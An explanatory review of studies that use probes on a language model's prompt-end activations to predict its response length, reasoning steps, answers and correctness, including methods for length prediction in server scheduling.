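# Predicting a language model's response length, structure and refusal from its prompt activations

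## What is there to read before a model writes its first word?

A large language model produces text piece by piece. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, emits one, and repeats the process on the longer text until it emits a stop marker. No step in this procedure sets the response's length or last line in advance. Before the first piece appears, though, the model has already done a great deal of computation on the prompt. The numbers this computation produces carry information about roughly how long the response will run, how many steps it will take, which answer it will end on, and whether it will be a refusal. Researchers extract this information with small statistical predictors called probes.

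Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Much of it comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The frontier models of late 2026 are far larger, and outsiders cannot see their internals.

### From the prompt to the prompt-end activation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 100,000, and turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a series of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and the next layer takes its input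 from it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. A 500-token prompt produces 14,000 activations in GPT-J.

Part of each layer works on every position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. For each position, attention compares a query vector with key vectors from other positions, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds in the weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. In models that generate text, attention is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so the software can store and reuse them. Because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start, the model processes them together in a single pass, called the prefill. After that it adds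 one position at a time.

With causal attention, the activation at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its response from this prompt-end activation, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives as the reason to probe there. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested how much the position matters by training probes on every token of multiple-choice questions to predict the model's eventual answer. On the dataset CosmoQA, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose steadily over later tokens and jumped at the final ones.

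In a chat model, the prompt usually ends with template tokens rather than the user's last word. These are special markers that the software wraps around each message to show who is speaking. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that in Llama 3 a marker closes the user's message and a header naming the assistant follows. The model continues the sequence from there. Hugging Face's software documentation, *Chat templates*, describes the same approach for chat models in general. Because these closing tokens are identical in every conversation, any difference between prompts in the activation at the last token must come through attention.

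The template tokens after the user's text also affect what the model does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that every model it tested refused fewer harmful requests when these tokens were removed. A probe on the user's last word can therefore give different results from a probe on the last template token, so a study has to state which position it used.

### Training a probe

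Studies in this literature use much the same method. Researchers take a set of prompts, typically a few thousand from a public dataset, and run each one through the model. They store the activation at the end of the prompt, at one layer or at all of them, then let the model respond normally.

A rule then turns each finished response into a label. For length, the rule counts tokens. For a final answer, it extracts the letter or number the model gave, whether or not it is correct. For refusal, it may look for stock refusal phrases or pass the text to a classifier. Ashok and May point out that such labels need no human annotators, and in their experiments fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe.

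The rule can still go wrong when the software cuts a response off at a maximum length. The true length is then unknown, and counting the truncated text would teach the probe to guess too low. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues therefore discarded such responses in *How Much is Left?* (2026), so their results apply only to responses that ended naturally.

Researchers fit a probe that predicts the labels from the stored activations, and they leave the language model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds the results, plus a constant. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used a slightly more powerful probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Studies differ in which layers they use. Ashok and May used the 18th of Llama's 32 layers for their main experiments, Merzouk and colleagues joined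 the activations of all layers into one long vector, and Dong and colleagues searched for the best layer.

The last step is to score the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. Dong and colleagues split their data 60:20:20. In a split like this, researchers use the largest part to train the probe, one smaller part to choose the layer and the probe's size, and the other to compute the final score. A different dataset is a harder test, because a probe can learn patterns found only in one collection of prompts.

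### A toy example, and three ways to keep score

Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and suppose that training has produced this linear probe for length:

predicted tokens = 40 × h₁ − 10 × h₂ + 100

Here is how it does on four new prompts, with invented numbers:

| Prompt | h₁ | h₂ | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | −2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
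| List three uses of salt | 0 | 2 | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Explain how a bicycle stays upright | 2 | −1 | 190 | 230 | 40 |
| Write a short story about a lighthouse | 5 | 0 | 300 | 280 | 20 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the last column, which is 20 tokens. Whether that is good depends on how much the lengths vary. Merzouk and colleagues compare their probes with a constant guess, the median length in the dataset. The median in our toy example is 146 tokens, and guessing it every time gives an MAE of 110, so the toy probe removes more than four fifths of the error.

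Correlation measures whether predictions and actual values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, is 0.98 in the table. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranking, and it is exactly 1 because the probe ranks the four responses correctly. Doubling every prediction would leave both correlations unchanged but raise the MAE to 145 tokens, which is worse than the constant guess. A high correlation therefore shows that a probe can sort prompts by expected length, but the predicted token counts may still be too inaccurate to use.

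For yes-or-no attributes such as refusal, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two prompts that led to refusals score 0.9 and 0.4, and three that led to normal answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Like correlation, the AUC measures only ordering, so anyone acting on the score still has to choose a threshold.

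### Determined is not the same as easy to read

Under greedy decoding, a model always emits the most probable token, so the prompt determines the entire response, including its length and final answer. These are settled before the first token appears, much as the thousandth digit of π is settled before anyone calculates it.

In principle, the activation at the end of the prompt determines them too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the standard transformer architecture described above, two different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, though the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and coarse rounding could in principle produce them. So the activation identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the response.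 A sufficiently elaborate decoder could predict length perfectly by reconstructing the prompt, running a copy of the model and counting the tokens, but its predictions would reveal nothing about how the model represents length. Such a decoder would also not be easy to build, because the reconstruction method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work.

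It is therefore nearly trivial to find that the activation contains information about the length. Showing that this information is easy to read is more interesting, and success with a simpler probe is stronger evidence of that. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the model must have already done most of the computation needed to produce the activation. Some of that computation may only register the wording of the prompt, so careful studies also test predictors that take only the text as input.

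In many systems, the prompt does not fully determine the response. These systems sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt yields responses of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues note that a probe can then only estimate the middle of a range.

The other is rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the hardware is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. For Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He requested 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt from a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts, which all agreed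 for the first 102 tokens. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Over a long response the effect can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On competition mathematics problems in the 16-bit format bfloat16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's response length for the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the combinations, compared with about 210 for an ordinary chat model of similar size. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on those problems disappeared for both models. Treating the response as fixed by the prompt is therefore a safe approximation for short answers but a poor one for long chains of thought in 16-bit arithmetic unless the software controls for batching.

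### Which activations later tokens can use

The prompt's activations stay in memory once generation starts, but later positions cannot use all of them equally. Attention in each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a layer 10 activation at the end of the prompt is available to layer 11 at every later position, and through layer 11 to the layers above. An activation from the final layer has no layer above it, so it is used only to produce the probabilities for the next token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that this token passes on little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had already proposed a redesign that would remove the restriction on which activations later positions can use.

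The restriction can reduce accuracy. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts in sequence. A model sometimes works out the first fact in such a late layer that the remaining layers cannot find the second. Routing the late activation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

The interpretation of a probe's result therefore depends on the layer. If a probe can predict response length from the activations at layer 15 of 32, later positions could in principle retrieve that information through attention, though the probe doesn't show that they do. If the probe can predict length only at the final layer, later positions can't access that information, and the model would have to derive it again from the prompt's lower-layer activations or from the text written so far.

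### Early work on looking ahead

The first studies in this line tried to predict the next few tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single activation from GPT-J contains information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the activation at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" might be enough to predict "York" as well as "New". The best method inserted the activation into an unrelated context, after a short prefix trained to bring the information out. At the best layers, in the middle of the model, it recovered the later token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before. The test used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text.

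Training scores each position on predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why prompt activations would contain information about the rest of the response. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) name two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because later positions will need them, even if they don't help predict the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

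To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the training signal that would reward an early position for helping a later one. On an artificial task built to require advance computation, ordinary models learned to do it and myopic ones performed far worse. On natural text the difference was small. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss (its prediction error, lower being better) of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 without, compared with 5.33 for a version with no access to earlier tokens. That supports breadcrumbs, but myopic training raised the loss more in larger models, among those of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later examined Gemma 2 2B and also favoured breadcrumbs. The features that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those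 that acted on the next token.

These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and five tokens ahead is much nearer than the end of an essay or the last line of a proof. A probe that predicts an essay's length or a proof's last line from the prompt-end activation could succeed under either explanation. Dong and colleagues asked the same question about whole responses, using six attributes that the first token does not reveal.

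## Which features of a whole response can be read from the end of the prompt?

Dong and colleagues sorted their six attributes into structure, content and behaviour. For each attribute, they used two datasets of prompts so they could train a probe on one and test it on the other.

| Attribute | Kind | What the model has to do | Datasets | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Structure | Answer an ordinary request | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens, up to 1,000 |
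| Reasoning steps | Structure | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps, up to 8 |
| Animal in a story | Content | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories, ROCStories | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Content | Explain briefly, then choose an option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | Which of five options |
| Correctness | Behaviour | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Right or wrong |
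| Factual consistency | Behaviour | Discuss a statement, then agree or express doubt | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the verdict matches the truth |

The paper calls correctness "answer confidence", but the label records only whether the model's choice matches the official answer, so a confident mistake and a hesitant one get the same label.

### Keeping the first token from giving the answer away

A probe can sometimes predict the end of a response from information about the next token alone. Dong and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no questions that the model must answer in the language of the prompt, either French or English. The language of the first token separates "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no", so a probe that detected only the language would appear to predict part of the final answer. They therefore require that the attribute being predicted cannot be inferred directly from the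 next token.

Their prompts and filters enforce this rule more strictly for some attributes than for others. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model has to explain or analyse before it answers, and for the content task the researchers discarded responses that opened with the answer. They also discarded stories with an animal in the first two words. Every maths solution must begin with "Step 1:", so a two-step solution and an eight-step one start with the same token. The length task has no such safeguard. Its requests go to the model unchanged, and the first word of a response may already hint at how long it will be.

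The rule also doesn't stop a probe from relying on the wording of the prompt. A story that opens beside a pond makes a frog more likely than a parrot, and a probe might detect only the pond. For the four classification tasks, Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing but not with a prompt-feature baseline, which predicts from the text of the prompt alone.

### How the researchers chose and tested the probes

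The main experiments cover Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a fine-tuned version trained further to follow instructions. Because base models don't reliably answer a bare request, the researchers gave them prompts containing worked examples, each ending with an end-of-response marker. All models used greedy decoding.

For every model and task, the researchers trained probes at each layer and at 11 widths (numbers of hidden units), which gives 352 combinations for a 32-layer model. The paper reports "the test scores for the best hyperparameters", averaged over three training runs, but does not say whether these were best on the validation data or on the test data. The researchers had set validation data aside, so they could have made the choice properly by using it.

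The difference matters most for weak results. Suppose the test set for a right-or-wrong attribute contained 400 examples and none of the probes had any skill. One probe would score 50% on average, but the best of 352 independent probes would score about 57%. Real probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller. It could make a classifier that barely beats guessing look respectable, but it could not produce a correlation of 0.8 from probes with no skill. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, avoids the problem by choosing one probe first and running it on the test data only once. It also includes two text-only baselines, one that uses only the number of words in the prompt and one that uses which words appear, giving more weight to rarer words.

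Dong and colleagues report in an appendix that they enlarged their datasets by cutting responses off at random points, storing the activation at each cut, and computing a new label. In the reasoning task, for example, the new label was the number of steps remaining. The main text presents the results as predictions from the prompt, but the paper doesn't say whether the test scores exclude these mid-response examples. If the test sets include them, the scores partly measure whether a probe can tell that a response is nearly over, which may be easier than predicting its length before it starts.

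### Length and reasoning steps

The table below gives the Spearman correlations from the conference version of the paper. Each cell lists the fine-tuned model's correlation first and the base model's second. The AlpacaEval and MATH columns are the harder test because their probes were trained on different datasets, UltraChat for AlpacaEval and GSM8K for MATH.

| Model | Length, UltraChat | Length, AlpacaEval | Steps, GSM8K | Steps, MATH |
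|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.85 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.66 |

For fine-tuned models, the probes ranked responses by length quite well within one collection of prompts and moderately well in another. The square of the Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in length that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. For the fine-tuned Qwen2, the correlation fell from 0.85 on UltraChat to 0.57 on AlpacaEval, so this share fell from 72% to 32%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes detect general patterns rather than the peculiarities of one dataset, but given this drop, the probes seem to detect both.

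Length was much harder to predict for base models than for fine-tuned ones. The researchers infer that fine-tuning strengthens the information about structure, which may be right, but part of the gap could come from the narrower range of lengths in the base models' responses. The two versions of each model received different prompts, and in the paper's plots the base models' responses reach about 400 or 500 tokens, while the fine-tuned models' reach 800 or 1,000. When lengths vary less, the same error in tokens produces a lower correlation.

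The results for reasoning steps fit the claim less well. The paper describes fine-tuned models as having stronger correlations across datasets here too, but on MATH the base model equalled or beat its fine-tuned counterpart in all four pairs. The difference is larger in the Pearson correlations, which were 0.53 to 0.59 for the base models and 0.12 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned Llama 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.12 and a Spearman correlation of 0.47, so its probe's predictions kept some of the ranking but had almost no linear relation to the actual number of steps.

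The length of a problem can also predict the number of steps, without any foresight by the model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether activations at the start of a chain of thought predict how long the reasoning will be. On most tasks the correlations were unstable and often low. Parity and Subsum were exceptions, but in both the reasoning gets longer as the input does. Prediction was poor on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points in a network, which can't be inferred from the size of the input. Problem length may also predict the number of steps in school maths, since a problem with more quantities usually takes more words to state and more steps to solve.

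*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a linear probe on the question's activations could predict the number of reasoning tokens, mainly in models from the Qwen series. The accuracy of such predictions seems to depend heavily on the task, so a good result on one collection of maths problems is weak evidence about another.

### Animals, answers and correctness

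Dong and colleagues balanced the classes for the other four attributes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer, and 50% for correctness and factual consistency. They report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number and are close to accuracy on balanced data like these. The probes beat guessing on all four attributes, for both base and fine-tuned models, and still did on the second dataset. The researchers take the base models' results as a sign that information about content and behaviour develops during the original training on text.

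Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. The animal task is also easier than it sounds, because the researchers kept only the four animals each model chose most often and dropped stories with none or several. Success on that set doesn't show that a probe could identify the animal in an arbitrary story. When probes predict correctness, the topic or phrasing of an exam question may be enough to identify many of the hard ones. Without a baseline that uses only features of the prompt, we can't tell from the scores how much the activations add to what a reader could guess from the question.

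### Where in the network the information appears

Dong and colleagues trained probes at every layer to find where each attribute is easiest to read. Length and the number of steps were hard to predict from the early layers, easiest from the middle ones, and somewhat harder near the end. Scores for content attributes peaked in later layers, rising suddenly in some models and gradually in others. Scores for correctness and factual consistency were roughly even across all but the first few layers. Later positions can retrieve an activation only in the layers above it, so they have fewer layers left to use information about the animal or the answer than information about length.

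*LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to obey length instructions, also found that information about the final length takes some layers to appear. At the first generated token, just after the prompt, it emerged mainly from around layer 10. At the last token of the response, the length could be read from layer 2 onwards. By then the whole response exists, so the activation only has to reflect how much text there is.

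The width a probe needs gives a rough idea of how complicated each signal is. In Dong and colleagues' tests, accuracy stopped improving at about 8 hidden units for behaviour attributes, 16 for structure and 32 for content, and very wide probes sometimes did worse because they overfitted. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a ranking of complexity, with behaviour the most accessible and content the least. But the behaviour probes separate two classes while the content probes separate four or five, and a probe with more classes will often need more units, however simply the model represents each one. The small widths do show that none of the six attributes requires an elaborate decoder.

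### Larger models

To test the effect of size, the researchers ran the length and animal tasks on ten fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They left out correctness and factual consistency because the larger models gave too few wrong answers. Within each family (Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5), the probes did better on larger models, but a larger model from one family could be harder to predict than a smaller one from another.

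Each family's trend rests on only two or three model sizes and could have more than one cause. Larger models might represent the coming response more clearly, but they also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more inputs. Their responses may also depend on the prompt more regularly, in which case a text-only predictor would improve too.

Other work has found effects that grow with model size on narrower tasks. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes at the end of a line of verse could predict the word that would complete the rhyme, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Probes trained to predict specific upcoming words in general text showed no comparable signal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applied a stricter, causal test to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and also found that planning ability increased with size. All these models are much smaller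 than the frontier models of late 2026, and given the differences between model families, the trend may not hold at that scale.

### Asking the model instead

If a model's activations contain information about length, the model might be able to report it. Dong and colleagues asked fine-tuned models to estimate, in tokens, how long their answer would be, and gave base models examples with the lengths filled in. They then compared the estimates with the lengths of the responses the models had written in a separate run.

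The base models' estimates had a correlation of about zero with the true lengths. The fine-tuned models did slightly better but still did much worse than the probes. A similar gap appeared when the researchers asked models which animal they would put in a story.

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled responses and the models were not. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, so the model was in effect predicting its response to a slightly different prompt. Unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit is a weaker explanation for the models' poor estimates, because a model that consistently estimated in words, or always guessed half the true length, would have lost little in Spearman correlation. These 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could not reliably rank their own answers from short to long, although a small network could do so from their activations.

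### Order and format

Length and step counts describe structure coarsely, without the order of the steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether a model's activations also encode its upcoming sequence of actions. It used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a task where random guessing would get one action in four right. A two-layer probe predicted the next action with 41.5% accuracy from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. For longer sequences of actions, however, the activations from before the reasoning preserved more of the route than those from after it. The decoder usually missed the exact number of actions but came close.

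Much less is known about whether a response will be prose, a list, a table, code or JSON (a standard notation for structured data). None of the studies described here trained a probe to tell these formats apart. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo et al., 2024), which examined whether a model will comply with an instruction in its prompt. Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted compliance with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks outside the training data, but the AUC fell to near 0.5 on new types of instruction. A probe trained to predict when a model will ignore a ban on certain words, for instance, may be useless for a limit on the number of sentences. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction their probes found was related more to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task was.

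Compliance is a different attribute from format. A probe might correctly predict that a model will fail to produce valid JSON without giving any information about what the model will produce instead. The same is true of the probes that Ashok and May trained to warn of format errors.

A direct test of format prediction would need careful design because the first token often reveals the format. A JSON response usually starts with a bracket, and the prompt-end activation must carry that information because the model computes the first token from it. The prompt also reveals the format when the user asks for JSON. Requests that specify no format would be more informative when the response opens with an ordinary sentence and only later turns into a list or a table.

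## How accurately can the length of a response be predicted?

Dong and colleagues reported correlations, which show how well a probe ranks responses by length but not how many tokens off its predictions are. Companies that run language models need both kinds of accuracy, because they share limited hardware among requests whose responses range from a few tokens to many thousands.

### Why servers need the length in advance

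Suppose a server generates one token per step and handles requests one at a time. Three requests arrive, needing 1,000, 100 and 50 tokens. If the server runs them in that order, they finish after 1,000, 1,100 and 1,150 steps, a mean completion time of about 1,083. If it runs the shortest first, they finish after 50, 150 and 1,150 steps, and the mean falls to 450. The total work is the same, and the long request finishes 150 steps later, but the short ones no longer wait behind it.

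For scheduling, it is more important that a predictor recognises long responses than that it ranks short ones correctly. If the server mixes up the two short requests, the mean is still only 467 steps. If it mistakes the 1,000-token request for the shortest, the mean is at least 1,067 steps and nearly all the benefit disappears.

Real servers generate many responses in parallel, but each response's stored keys and values take up memory, and the amount grows with every token. When the memory is full, new requests have to queue. A ranking of requests by predicted length is enough to order a single queue, but a system with several machines must also choose a machine for each request. To do that, it has to add up the work waiting on each machine, which requires length estimates in tokens.

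In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on an overloaded system with one unit for prefill and three for generation. The standard set-up assigned requests to the three generation units in rotation and served each queue in order of arrival. When predicted lengths guided both decisions, 99% of short requests (under 800 tokens) finished within 39.0 seconds, compared with 59.8 seconds in the standard set-up. Total output rose by only about 3%, because reordering requests does not reduce the work. Most of the time saved for short requests came from running them first, and little from spreading the load.

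### From asking the model to reading its activations

In one early approach, Zheng and colleagues (2023) prompted or fine-tuned a chat model to state the length of its response, as described by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*. This adds a delay, because the model has to write the estimate before the answer. Other groups fine-tuned small separate models, such as BERT, to estimate the length from the prompt, but then the server has to run a second model for every request. Shahout and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small neural network to predict length from a Llama model's activations, which the model computes anyway.

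Wen and colleagues tested their own method and versions of all these approaches on the same collection of conversations, ShareGPT. The table gives the MAE in tokens for estimates made before the response begins. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, so its responses are longer.

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 283 | 936 |
| BERT, from the prompt's text | 133 | 262 |
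| Small network on the activations | 85 | 211 |
| OUTLETS | 81 | 187 |
| *Mean response length (standard deviation)* | *356 (277)* | *1,054 (537)* |

When Wen and colleagues prompted the models to estimate response length, the estimates were less accurate than always guessing the mean. That constant guess has an MAE no larger than the standard deviation of the lengths, which is 277 tokens for Llama and 537 for Qwen. Fine-tuning the models for the task, as Zheng and colleagues did, might improve their estimates.

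The network that used activations predicted Llama's response lengths with 36% less error than BERT, and Qwen's with 20% less. But BERT is much weaker at understanding text than either model, so a stronger model might be able to infer the same information from the prompt's text alone.

### Newer methods

OUTLETS builds on speculative decoding, which many servers use to save time. A small draft module guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together. Wen and colleagues reasoned that a module trained to look ahead might also contain useful information about when the response will stop. Their module combines and processes the main model's activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, then passes the result to one part that guesses tokens and another that predicts the length. If the server already runs such a module, the length prediction adds only 0.7 milliseconds.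 However, the researchers switched speculative decoding off for the serving test, so the system would have had to run the module just to predict the length.

The draft module is itself a small transformer, and removing it hurt accuracy more than any other change. Some of the advantage over the simpler network therefore comes from computation that the main model does not do. OUTLETS is useful evidence about how well a server can predict length, but weaker evidence about how the main model represents length.

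Xie and colleagues looked for better information elsewhere in the prompt. Their entropy-guided pooling combines the final-layer activations of all the prompt's tokens, giving more weight to those where the model was more uncertain about the next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. The weight of token *i* is:

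wᵢ = exp(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Hⱼ)

where Hᵢ is the entropy at that token. In a prompt of three tokens with entropies of 0.5, 2 and 3, the weights would be 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69. The last and most uncertain token would supply more than two thirds of the combined vector. A small network then assigns probabilities to 20 ranges of length, and the prediction is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities.

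To test the method, Xie and colleagues built ForeLen, a benchmark of 23,556 prompts. About 93% are maths, coding and science problems, with responses collected during reinforcement learning. The rest involve working on long documents or reasoning about detailed instructions. For Qwen2.5 7B, entropy-guided pooling had an MAE of 103 tokens, averaged over the three groups, compared with 127 for the last token alone and 155 for a plain average of all tokens. Nearly all the improvement over the last token came from long documents (82 against 135) and maths, coding and science problems (95 against 105). These results suggest that a small predictor cannot easily extract everything relevant to length from the last token's activation, even though that activation can in principle reflect a whole document.

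Entropy-guided pooling did not have the lowest error in every scenario, although the paper describes it as the best in all of them. For example, on the reasoning prompts for Qwen2.5 7B, its error was 134 tokens, against 124 for Shahout and colleagues' method. That group has only 110 test prompts, which is too few to show which method is more accurate there.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a second language model for the job. It starts as a copy of an existing model, receives an extra output that predicts the remaining length, and then learns from large numbers of sampled responses. Its target is a compressed version of the length:

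value = −(1 − γⁿ)

where *n* is the number of tokens still to come and γ is a constant slightly below 1. With γ = 0.997, the setting for the Qwen2.5 models, the value is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain, −0.95 when 1,000 remain and −0.998 when 2,000 remain. On this scale the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens is about as large as the difference between 0 and 16. The compression keeps a few enormous responses from dominating the training, but it also gives the model little reason to separate long responses from very long ones. Zhang and colleagues chose γ so that only about 1% of responses are long enough to have values beyond −0.99.

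Larger versions of the second model predicted better. The average error of predictions made at the end of the prompt, as a share of the true length, fell from 17.0% at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.8% at 32 billion on maths, and from 33.0% to 17.1% on everyday instructions. The test was easier than those used for other methods, which makes these figures look much better by comparison. For each prompt, the researchers drew 64 responses and compared the prediction with a kind of average of their lengths, which removes most of the random variation between responses. When they compared predictions with the lengths of individual responses to 8,192 held-out maths problems, the second model had an error of 26.9% and a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Entropy-guided pooling had an error of 32.6% and a correlation of 0.34 on the same problems.

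The second model predicts the length of the first model's response without using its activations. At the end of the prompt, both models have read only the prompt. The second model's lead over entropy-guided pooling therefore shows how much a capable model can predict from the prompt alone, given enough training.

### What a linear probe can recover

These methods all add computation of their own, so we learn little from them about how directly the main model's activations encode length. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with linear probes, training a separate probe for each model on each dataset. They used three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. Five of the seven datasets contain natural-language questions. The other two, Count and Countdown, are artificial. Count prompts ask the model to count from 0 to a number between 0 and 300, and Countdown prompts ask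 it to count down from such a number, so the prompt determines the length of a correct response.

The table shows the probe's MAE at the end of the prompt, followed by the MAE of always guessing the median length of the test responses.

| Dataset | Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Counting up | 30 / 150 | 31 / 148 | 135 / 263 |
| Countdown | Counting down | 5 / 150 | 8 / 151 | 36 / 265 |
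| GSM8K | School maths | 42 / 59 | 80 / 116 | 75 / 85 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 115 / 166 | 132 / 194 | 132 / 175 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 117 / 204 | 135 / 205 | 132 / 196 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Long reasoning problems | 142 / 212 | 199 / 273 | 165 / 196 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual questions | 44 / 58 | 111 / 161 | not run |

The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 cases. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 12% to 43% lower. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because the models sampled their responses. On Llama's GSM8K responses, a predictor using only the prompt's wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

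On GSM8K, the probe predicts response length with an error of 42 tokens, for responses that average about 227 tokens. This is only a modest improvement over guessing the median length every time, which is off by 59 tokens on average, because Llama's solutions to these problems are all fairly similar in length. On MMLU-Pro the probe's error is larger, at 117 tokens, but it reduces the error of guessing the median by a much larger share.

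The low error on Countdown doesn't prove that the activations express the length of a count in a general way, because the probe had already seen every test prompt. Each counting task has only 301 possible prompts, and the training and test sets both contain all of them. The probe also had far more weights than examples. For Llama, its input was the joined activations of all layers, a vector of about 135,000 entries, so it could have learned each prompt's length separately. Seeing the prompts in training was not enough for accurate prediction, however, since the error on Count was still 30 tokens for Llama and 135 for Mistral.

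In a single training run on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the probe's error on GSM8K was 49.5 tokens, against 69.9 for the constant guess. The ratio of 0.71 is almost the same as Llama's 0.72. This is some evidence that the signal is still present in a model four times the size, but it comes from one dataset, and frontier models are much larger still.

### The responses that are missing

Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded every response that had not finished by then. For Llama, this removed fewer than 1% of the GSM8K responses and 16% of the MATH test responses. It also removed 31% of the OpenThoughts-1k test responses and 37.5% of the training responses, which left 138 for testing and about 500 for training.

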